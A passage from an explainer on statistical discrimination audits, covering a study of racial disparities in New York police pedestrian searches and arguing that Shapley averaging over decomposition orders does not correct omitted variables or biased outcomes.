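An auditor needs an outcome that the biased decisions didn't produce. For 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, Jung and colleagues used whether a search found a weapon. They estimated each person's probability of carrying a weapon from all the recorded features, then compared search rates among people with similar probabilities. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people at the same estimated risk. The disparities were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every feature separately. But the police learned who had a weapon only by searching, so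 the estimates for people they didn't search depend on searched and unsearched people with the same recorded features being equally likely to carry one.

### Why averaging over orders doesn't help

Shapley averaging fixes none of these problems. In the licence, promotion and admissions examples, both orders of switching give the same split, so averaging them doesn't change it. The average still shows 2 dollars of apparent discrimination in the labour market that treats everyone equally, and none in the company that promotes too few women.

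Averaging over orders removes only the differences that come from the choice of order. Every order uses the same features and recorded outcomes, so the Shapley value doesn't correct for an analysis that omits the licence, takes the promotions as given or uses outcomes that reflect the assessors' bias.
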